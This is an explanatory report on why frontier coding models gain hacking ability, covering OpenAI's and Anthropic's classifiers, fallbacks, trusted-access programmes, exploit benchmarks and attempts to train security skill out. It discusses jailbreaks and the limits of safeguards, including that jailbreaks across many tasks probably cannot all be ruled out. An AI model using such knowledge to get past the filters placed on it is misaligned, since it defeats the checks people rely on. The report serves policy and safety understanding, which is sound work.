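# Coding ability and limits on hacking assistance in frontier AI models

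## What is the conflict between good coding and limits on hacking help?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now write, test and repair code well enough that companies sell them as programmers. The same skills help them find security flaws and work out how an attacker could exploit those flaws. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both sell models for programming and spent much of 2026 working out how to limit the help those models give with hacking.

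A user who asks a coding agent to check a program for security flaws may be a maintainer who wants to fix them or an intruder who wants to use them to break in. (A coding agent is a model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.) Both users want the agent to do exactly the same work until it reports its findings. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives almost the same example and acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have caused trouble for people working in good faith, because the request looks the same either way.

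The agent in this example is looking for a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. To do damage, the intruder still needs an exploit, which is code or input that uses the vulnerability to do something unauthorised, such as reading another customer's files. A maintainer often wants an exploit too, because a working one proves that the flaw is real, and running it again after the repair shows whether the repair worked.

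The form of the program also does little to distinguish defenders from attackers. Source code is the program text that people write, and a binary is the compiled machine code that vendors usually ship to users. A maintainer has the source, while an outsider may have only the binary. But anyone can download the source of open-source software, and many defenders study binaries professionally. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists analyzing compiled software without its source among the new abilities of a model for vetted defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does make some use of the distinction. It says that all users may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, and warns that Anthropic's filters may interrupt other security work. The word "own" is hard to apply, because a source file seldom shows whether the person who uploaded it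 has the owner's permission.

A penetration test is an attack on a system, authorised by its owner, to find its weaknesses. Without that permission, it would be a crime. Testers break in, give themselves more access rights and move from machine to machine, much as a criminal attacker would. In a note on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic says that context separates legitimate work from harmful work, including who is doing it and under what authorisation. Many security skills and tools are dual use, meaning that they serve both defenders and attackers. OpenAI likewise says that defensive and offensive security work often rely on the same knowledge.

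The developers' own announcements suggest that this problem extends beyond security products, because hacking and programming are not separate skills. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) presented a single model as the company's most advanced for both professional software engineering and defensive security. Two months later, Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the abilities that made its successor good at writing, testing and reasoning about code also raised serious security concerns. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described significant advances in both coding and security from the same few days of tests on one unreleased model. This is suggestive but weak evidence that the skills are inseparable, because a developer can train for both at once, and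 by then OpenAI was doing so.

### Ability, willingness and product

When someone says a model "can't" write exploits, they could be talking about the model's ability, its willingness, or the product. Ability is what the model can do when nothing holds it back. Willingness is what it will do when a user asks; the word is shorthand for a tendency that comes from training and implies nothing about whether the model has wishes. The product is what a customer gets once the company has put its filters around the model. People constantly confuse these, and a statement that is true of one is often false of another.

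Developers change a model's willingness to help mainly through safety training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. OpenAI began security-specific safety training with GPT-5.2. To change the product, developers add classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Adding a classifier doesn't change the model, so a company can turn it off for one customer and keep it on for another. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests by mistake, which is called a false positive, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells customers that a block does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

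Instead of simply refusing a blocked request, a system can use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a fallback for users of GPT-5.3-Codex, whose suspicious requests went to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic sends Fable 5 requests that its classifiers catch to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user so. The safety of this arrangement depends on the second model being too weak to carry out the harmful requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones.

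A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. It may defeat the safety training, the classifiers or both, but it cannot give the model an ability it lacks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports how often different versions of a model completed requests for advanced security work, such as building chains of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with the product's filters in place and 2.0% without them. OpenAI then trained Sol further on security tasks and trained it to refuse less. The resulting model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. The filters therefore made little difference on these requests, and nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training.

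The 95% comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built in-house to measure the drop in refusals. It counts whether a model responds to a request, so it doesn't show that Sol was the weaker hacker. On ExploitBench, a test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol without the filters did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. The Cyber version did better on an easier exploit test.

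On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has classifiers for security requests. Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, with those classifiers off. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on a set of offensive security tasks, with the classifiers set to block outright instead of falling back, and it made no progress on any of them. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test, so the result applies to users who accept a refusal. Fable 5 still has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the strongest model in the world for security work.

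A model's refusals can also distort a test of its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology. GPT-5.2-Thinking seemed to have become worse at a test of laboratory know-how, but it had refused or, for safety reasons, only partly answered 30% of the questions. The figure for the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex was 0.1%. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A hacking test that scores refusals as failures would understate a model's skill in the same way, and the error would be largest for the models with the most safety training.

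Two users of the same model may also face different limits. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can make the model more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Limits can also depend on how users access a model. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately, but Goldman notes that OpenAI held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

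### The models and their dates

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model is graded High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It is graded Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. Both grades describe ability before any safeguards. OpenAI can also assign a grade as a precaution. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it classes that model as High but says it has no definitive evidence that the model can automate an attack from end to end.

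| Date (2026) | Developer | Model | What it is, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding model for paying users; the first that OpenAI classed as High in security |
| April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Limited release to defenders and makers of critical software |
| April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less, for vetted defenders |
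| April | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | General use |
| June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | General use, with security classifiers on |
| June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Same model as Fable 5 with security classifiers off, for a small group |
| July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | General use |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | General use; the first that OpenAI classed as Critical in security |
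| September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | General use; vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.1 |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Security model for authorised researchers |
| November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | General use |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only as products, whereas OpenAI's Cyber models have had extra training, so they differ from its general-purpose models in their willingness to help with hacking and, to some degree, in ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the latest Cyber model is for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and confirming that they are real, and is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that only authorised security researchers may use it.

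Price is a poor guide to hacking ability. In October 2026 Anthropic called Opus 5.5, a model in its cheaper line, its most capable yet for security work. GPT-6 Astra has a Critical label, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked the creation of exploits.

### Three possible answers

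A developer that wants to sell a model's programming ability but withhold help with hacking could try to keep the model from learning hacking skills. If it works, this is the most attractive option, because a jailbreak would have nothing to unlock and the developer would not need classifiers that get in honest users' way. But a model that cannot recognise a security flaw may also be bad at avoiding one in its own code or repairing one in somebody else's. OpenAI has taken the opposite approach, and describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it directly trained to identify vulnerabilities.

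The developer could instead leave the skill in and block particular tasks through safety training, classifiers or both. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, sorting security requests into four categories that run from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. It then has to weigh letting attackers through against blocking legitimate maintainers, since stricter classifiers stop more of both groups. Anthropic chose strict classifiers at launch and said that some users would find them frustrating. Because the model still has the ability, a jailbreak can unlock it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every jailbreak that works across many tasks, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

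The remaining option is to restrict who may use the skill. Trusted access means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI defends this approach by arguing that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access. In April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber. Under either approach, defenders who have not passed the checks get the same refusals as any other unverified user. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

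Both companies block certain tasks for the general public but lift some of these blocks for vetted users. How much a developer blocks therefore depends partly on how well it can vet people. Anthropic, for example, recognises that penetration testing and exploit development are everyday work for security professionals, but it expects to keep blocking them in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

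## Why does better coding bring better hacking?

Developers may not be able to keep hacking skill out of a coding model. The simplest reason is that most of the work of repairing a bug is also needed to exploit it.

### Repairing a bug and attacking through it

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg keeps a table of which piece of a picture each small block belongs to, and one number in the table means that a block hasn't been assigned to a piece yet. The programmers assumed that no picture would have enough pieces for a real one to get that number. Ordinary videos have far fewer pieces than that, but the program didn't enforce the limit.

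A maintainer who wants to fix a flaw like this and an intruder who wants to use it both begin by reading a lot of code that other people wrote. They have to work out what the author assumed and probably never wrote down. Then they need to find an input that breaks the assumption and run the program on it to see whether it fails. The first attempt often doesn't work, so they look at what happened, change the input and try again.

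Once both can reproduce the failure, the maintainer changes the program to handle the input safely, then checks that everything else still works. The intruder instead tries to exploit the failure, for example to run commands on somebody else's machine. The FFmpeg flaw looked much harder to exploit than to find. The model could crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be challenging to build a working exploit from the crash.

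Anthropic's testers ran these searches in Claude Code, the company's ordinary coding agent, and essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check the guess, added debugging code where useful, and wrote a bug report. A programmer tracking down an ordinary crash takes the same steps.

Running code is not enough to expose a bad assumption. Fuzzing, the usual automated method, runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Test* that fuzzers had run the faulty FFmpeg line more than five million times without flagging it.

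Their own experiment measures some of the shared stages separately. They gave models the source code of real C and C++ programs and asked for an input that would send the program down a chosen branch, one of the paths it can take depending on its input. Programmers also have to do this when they write thorough tests, so the task isn't specific to security. In one version the model could only read the code, and in the other it could also check how close each attempt had come. Across seven models, the average success rate was 19.3% without this feedback and 36.4% with it, so testing and revising added almost as much as reading alone had achieved.

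Even with feedback, the models got the program to the right function in 75.2% of trials but met the condition at the branch in fewer than half of those. Working out exactly what the input had to look like was harder than finding the right place in the code. The models all came from Chinese developers and weren't the strongest available, so I would put little weight on the absolute figures.

The tools around the model also mattered. Shi and colleagues ran five of the models in both Claude Code and another agent framework, Terminus 2. All five did better in Claude Code, most by a wide margin. Kimi-K2.6, for example, scored 35.0% in Claude Code and 3.7% in Terminus 2. It isn't clear why, but some of what makes a product good for programming evidently helps with this work too.

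Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests attack and repair separately. In the attack tasks, the agent gets a program's source code and must produce a file that makes the program crash. In the repair tasks, it also gets a file that causes a crash and the crash report, and must fix the program. Repair therefore starts with the kind of file that the agent has to produce in the attack tasks. The tasks differ more in how they are graded. A crashing file passes if it crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. A patch must compile, stop the crash, and leave the program behaving like the maintainers' repaired version on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

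Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) argue in *CWE-bench* that defence is harder than attack, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix all of them without breaking the software. Their example is a file server that should hand out files from only one folder. Every part of the program that builds a file name from a user's request needs the same check, and switching off downloads doesn't count as a repair. Running an exploit also shows whether it works, whereas a patch that stops one attack may leave a variant of it open.

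The test used 250 tasks, each of which gave the agent a real codebase with planted flaws but didn't tell it what the flaws were, where they were or how many there were. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, produced a complete repair in 67% of single attempts. An agent that does well on such tasks has to find flaws unaided and anticipate variants of an attack, so a good automated defender already has much of what an attacker needs. Skill at attacking carries over less to defense, because an attacker doesn't need to write clean patches.

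### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

If the two jobs share this much, a model that gets better at programming should get better at hacking without anyone aiming for it. Anthropic says this happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model for its security abilities. They attribute those abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at patching.

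Anthropic's best-known evidence comes from Firefox 147. The company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn those flaws into working exploits, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

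Anthropic's system card for the model describes the formal version of the test and explains what those numbers count. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and made five attempts from each, so 181 successes out of 250 would be a rate of about 72%. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another place, which a program in a web page should never be able to do.

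Almost all of the 181 successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one. None of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's browser by itself, because the testers had removed the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious web page can do, along with other defences.

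In Anthropic's other comparison, the model must also find the flaws. The test uses about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuous fuzzing. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where these programs take in data. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1 to tier 5, where tier 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2, and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

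These are a developer's tests of its own product, but outside results support the same conclusion. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tried the model on hacking puzzles and on a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

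Anthropic's explanation for the jump is much harder to check than the jump itself. The company removed passages about training environments from *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its public risk report on the model, to protect intellectual property. As a result, an outsider can't tell how many of the coding exercises in training involved security bugs. Real projects have plenty of these bugs, and a company could reasonably classify exercises on them as programming.

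The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out learning from public code, bug trackers and technical writing, which are full of security material that a model can learn from without anyone setting out to teach hacking. Carlini and colleagues give direct evidence of this in a footnote, which says that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to other people's published exploit walkthroughs when they had it exploit known Linux flaws. Elsewhere they credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". The model can't have remembered a flaw that nobody had found before, but it may well have remembered similar ones.

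So Anthropic's statement fits two explanations. General skill may have been enough on its own, or it may have let the model use extensive security knowledge it already had. The difference matters to a developer who hopes to keep hacking skill out of a model, because removing the security material would do much good only in the second case.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Opus 4.6 found the Firefox flaws but almost always failed to exploit them. The same gap appears in other tests.

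*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can read a description of a known flaw and produce an input that triggers it. Two newer tests also measure what the agent can do after triggering a flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws from Chrome's engine and checks for 16 separate abilities on the way to full control. ExploitGym uses 898 patched flaws from a wider range of software and requires the agent to run its own code on the target. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that every model they ran on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further.

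| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Exploit flaws, starting from known crashes | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| ExploitGym | Run its own code through a given flaw (898 tasks) | 15 tasks | 157 tasks |
| ExploitBench | Run its own code in Chrome's engine (41 flaws) | 0 flaws | 21 flaws |

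The contrast is real, though the table exaggerates it somewhat. A score of 67% can't rise tenfold, while a score near zero can.

Exploiting a flaw usually takes several steps, all of which have to work. If there are ten, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will succeed in about 11% of attempts, and a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60%. Real exploits aren't this regular, and a model can redo a step that failed. Still, the example shows how a moderate gain in reliability, of the kind that also makes a model a better programmer, can look like a sudden jump in hacking ability.

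Finding flaws leaves more room for failed attempts, because a crash confirms a correct guess and many copies of a model can search different files at once. The search can succeed even if most copies fail. An older model with enough runs may therefore find much of what a newer one finds.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence with this distinction in mind. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

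Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI replies that some of those tests were too easy to separate the two models, and that others used an early version of Mythos Preview. Consistent with this, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, while the early version and GPT-5.5 each finished it in three.

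It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, many of which had early access to the model, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and the same amount of searching with an older model might have found many of the same ones. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which says that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw someone has already pointed out is probably easier than finding it in a large codebase, so I wouldn't give AISLE's claim much weight.

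Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this result as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. It could equally mean that curl had few flaws left to find, in which case we can't learn much from it about the difference between models.

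Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws probably because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Part of this advantage comes from its skill with exploits, since it can confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Finding flaws and exploiting them can improve at different rates, but progress in exploitation also helps a model find flaws.

A single product can also be better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. In *BountyBench* (2025), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% to 90% of the flaws they worked on but exploited only 32.5% to 57.5%. Agents without special coding tools were more balanced, patching 35% to 60% and exploiting 37.5% to 67.5%. This may be because the coding products came with file-editing tools, which help a great deal with patches but very little with exploits. These results are from May 2025,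 and newer models have improved most where those agents were weak.

### Do security scores follow coding scores?

If the skills are closely linked, models that score well on programming should also score well on security. There are few direct measurements of this, and the closest ones show mixed results.

AISI compared the speed of progress in the two fields. It estimates the length of task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For security tasks, this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. For software engineering, which AISI calls a related but broader skill, it doubled every 4.2 months, according to data from the research non-profit METR. The figures are close, but in November 2025 AISI still estimated eight months for security, so some of the match may be luck. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the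 security trend by a wide margin. Almost everything that AI models do improved over this period, so the fact that both skills improved is weak evidence of a special link between coding and hacking.

Scores are also correlated across quite different fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories (1 would mean identical rankings). *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 between a coding benchmark and a test of graduate-level science across 34 models. Squaring that gives 0.52, so about half of the variation in one score is associated with variation in the other.

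Neither of these studies singles out security, but they do provide a baseline. Scores on coding and science questions already correlate at around 0.7, so a similar correlation between coding and hacking scores would be unremarkable. Epoch AI also warns that correlations are higher when a comparison spans several years, because old models are worse than new ones at almost everything.

Some experiments from 2025 point in the opposite direction. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on three sets of hacking puzzles. A 32-billion-parameter model specially trained in software engineering solved 12.7% on average, while a general-purpose model of the same size from the same Qwen2.5 family solved 23.2%. Wang and colleagues found something similar on CyberGym, where models specialised for software engineering reproduced at most 2.0% of the flaws, while the best general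 models at the time reproduced about 20%. They suggest that the usual coding benchmarks require small, local changes, whereas reproducing a flaw requires following an input from the program's entry point to the faulty line.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the claim that better coding brings better hacking, but I think they reveal more about narrow training than about coding. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that one benchmark gives only a partial and noisy measure of programming ability, especially when developers have tuned a model to it. The specialised models in both experiments had been tuned in this way. Some may also have been unable to handle the format of the puzzles. The smallest software-engineering model that Zhuo and colleagues tested solved no puzzles at first, but solved 46.2% of the easiest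 set after training on about 9,500 worked examples. That gain seems too large for a model that had lacked the skill.

General models' scores on CyberGym rose from about 20% to 83% in less than a year. Broad improvement in programming and reasoning seems to carry over to security in a way that practice on one kind of repair task does not.

Refusals now make the link between coding and hacking ability harder to measure. Vals AI's November 2026 leaderboard counts refusals as failures, and GPT-6 Astra scores 41% on it, close to the bottom, despite its Critical grade. Opus 5.5 scores 55% in its ordinary form and 75% in an entry that appears to use Anthropic's verification programme for defenders.

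Even a very high correlation between coding and hacking skills wouldn't show that they are inseparable, because larger models and longer training raise both. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a leap in exploitation similar to Mythos Preview's, but OpenAI gave Sol security training, so its results don't show what coding skill produces by itself. To find out, a developer would have to remove the security training, keep the rest the same, and measure how much of each skill remained.

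## Can hacking skill be left out of a coding model in training?

Anthropic has done something close to the experiment just described. The company says it tried to limit the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.7, and that it did not deliberately train the later models Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in security.

A developer can try to keep hacking skill out of a model at three points. The model first learns from a large collection of text and code, a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains it further on tasks and feedback, which is called post-training. The developer can filter security material out of the pretraining data, leave security tasks out of post-training, or try to remove the skill once the model has it, which researchers call unlearning.

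### What each approach would have to achieve

Any of these would succeed if scores on hacking tests fell while scores on coding tests held. The fairest comparison is with a twin model that had the same training apart from this one change. Developers rarely publish results for such a twin, so outsiders mostly compare a model with its predecessor. This comparison provides much weaker evidence because successive models differ in many ways.

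Leaving out security tasks is the approach that takes the least work. It works if hacking skill comes mainly from practice at hacking, but will achieve little if general programming practice teaches most of that skill. The developer also has to decide what counts as a security task, which isn't obvious when, for example, an exercise has the model fix a crash caused by a malformed file.

Developers can also act earlier, by using an automated check to remove material such as exploit walkthroughs from the pretraining text. Borderline material is harder to handle, including bug reports, patch notes and advice on writing safe code. If the filter leaves it in, the model can still learn plenty about hacking, but taking it out removes text that helps the model avoid flaws in its own programs. No filter can remove the kind of reasoning that exposed the FFmpeg flaw without removing ordinary programming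 too. A coding agent that can search the web may also look up some of the missing facts. Testing a filter properly is expensive because the developer has to pretrain a second model for comparison.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company cleaned the training data with methods that included removing duplicates and classifying text. The card doesn't mention removing security material. Opus 5 is therefore a test of leaving security tasks out of training, and provides little evidence about filtering security material out of the data.

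Unlearning starts from a model that already has the skill, so the developer can compare the same model before and after. But a low score afterwards may mean that the model has lost the skill, learned to refuse, or become worse at everything. If it has only learned to refuse, a jailbreak could get around the refusals. To show that the skill is gone, a developer would have to rule out refusal and general decline, then check that further training doesn't restore it.

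### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to hold back one skill

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing it would restrict Mythos Preview. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security abilities, that is, to lower them relative to its other skills. It didn't name the method in the announcement or say whether the released model kept any resulting reduction.

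The scores look like a success at first. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can solve real coding problems in actively maintained software projects. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives all three models' scores on it. The CyberGym scores come from Anthropic and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which also covers older models. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises the Firefox results from the Opus 4.7 system card.

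| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Programming | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws | 73.8% | 73.1% | 83.1% |
| Firefox 147 | Full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7's programming score rose by 10.9 points over the previous model's, while its CyberGym score fell by 0.7. Opus 4.8 then gained only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro but 5.7 on CyberGym. If the two skills normally rise together, something may have held back Opus 4.7's CyberGym score.

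The difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on CyberGym should be treated with caution, though. Anthropic first reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6, then raised it to 73.8% after changing the test's settings to draw out more of the model's ability. That 7.2-point increase came from the set-up alone and is ten times the difference between the two models. CyberGym was also becoming less useful, and Anthropic had dropped it by July because the best models were scoring near the maximum.

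Opus 4.7 did clearly better than Opus 4.6 on the Firefox test. Full exploits were rare for both models, but Opus 4.6 made at least partial progress in 22.8% of attempts. For Opus 4.7, Mowshowitz gives 45.2%, while Anthropic later put it at 35.2%. The experiments may have slowed the growth of some security skills, or they may have had no effect and CyberGym may have been a poor measure. We can't tell which from the public scores without a comparison model trained in the same way but without the experiments.

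Even on the favourable reading, the effect was small compared with that of filters. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the CyberGym flaws with its classifiers off and 7.1% with them on.

### Opus 5, trained without security tasks

Opus 5 is the most informative public case. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that it intentionally avoided training the model on security tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The two models came out eight weeks apart under the same policy, so Anthropic attributes any gain in hacking skill to the model becoming more capable in general.

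Anthropic ran several tests on both models and on Mythos 5, with its safeguards switched off.

The OSS-Fuzz test used about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects, a harder selection than in the Mythos Preview test described earlier. The model again got no hint about what might be wrong. Any crash that corrupted memory earned a partial score, and full marks required complete control.

For Firefox 147, Anthropic repeated the earlier design, in which the model starts from known crashes. The model gets full marks for a working exploit and half marks for controlling one of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values it calculates with.

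In ExploitBench, the model gets the patch for each of 41 flaws and has to build an exploit. Anthropic ran five attempts per flaw in each of two versions of the test, for a total of 410. In one version, the model is prompted to continue if it stops early.

CyScenarioBench, developed by the security company Irregular, tests whole operations. The model has to plan and carry out a series of dependent steps on a simulated network, choose between branches, keep within constraints and recover from its mistakes. The network has simulated employees with varying awareness of security, and monitoring that responds to the attack. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have seen the answers. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

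| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Hacking ability improved more over Opus 4.8 than programming ability did. Full exploits rose sixfold on Firefox and from two to 99 on ExploitBench, and the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any success doubled. In programming, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 69.2% to 79.2%, and the score on FrontierBench, a set of harder engineering and science tasks, rose from 21.1% to 43.3%.

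These results are strong evidence that leaving out security exercises won't keep a coding model weak at hacking. As with Mythos Preview, they don't show that Opus 5 learned to hack without any security material, since it also trained on public internet data and outsiders can't inspect its coding exercises. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws, so its training data may include descriptions of some of them.

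On ExploitBench, Opus 5 also roughly matched Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted in April. In the version with encouragement, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the 16 abilities and Mythos Preview averaged 9.90. Opus 5's later runs had a longer time limit, but that probably explains little, since Opus 4.8 rose only from 5.45 to 5.56 between the same two sets of runs. Mythos Preview stayed ahead on full Firefox exploits, at about 71% to 52%, and on OSS-Fuzz, where it fully controlled 12 targets to Opus 5's four. Still, Opus 5 came less than four months later and was a cheaper model for general use.

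Anthropic gave Opus 5 classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, rather than relying on the training policy to make the model safe to release.

### Was exploitation held back?

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains substantially behind at exploiting them. The best support for this comes from OSS-Fuzz, where the two models had some success on almost the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 gained full control of three times as many.

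Anthropic draws the same conclusion from a Firefox test, but the argument is weaker there. The test supplies the crashes, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws unaided. Opus 5 got at least half marks in almost as many attempts as Mythos 5 (218 and 225), but it completed the exploit in 60% of those attempts, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and about 13% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 could usually begin to take control of the program but often failed to complete the exploit.

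The size of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 produced three-quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 59% as many on Firefox, and under a third as many on OSS-Fuzz, where the counts are small. Anthropic also ran a version of ExploitGym with 869 known flaws, and says Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 when each attempt was limited to two hours. "Substantially behind" fits the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz results but is somewhat strong for ExploitBench.

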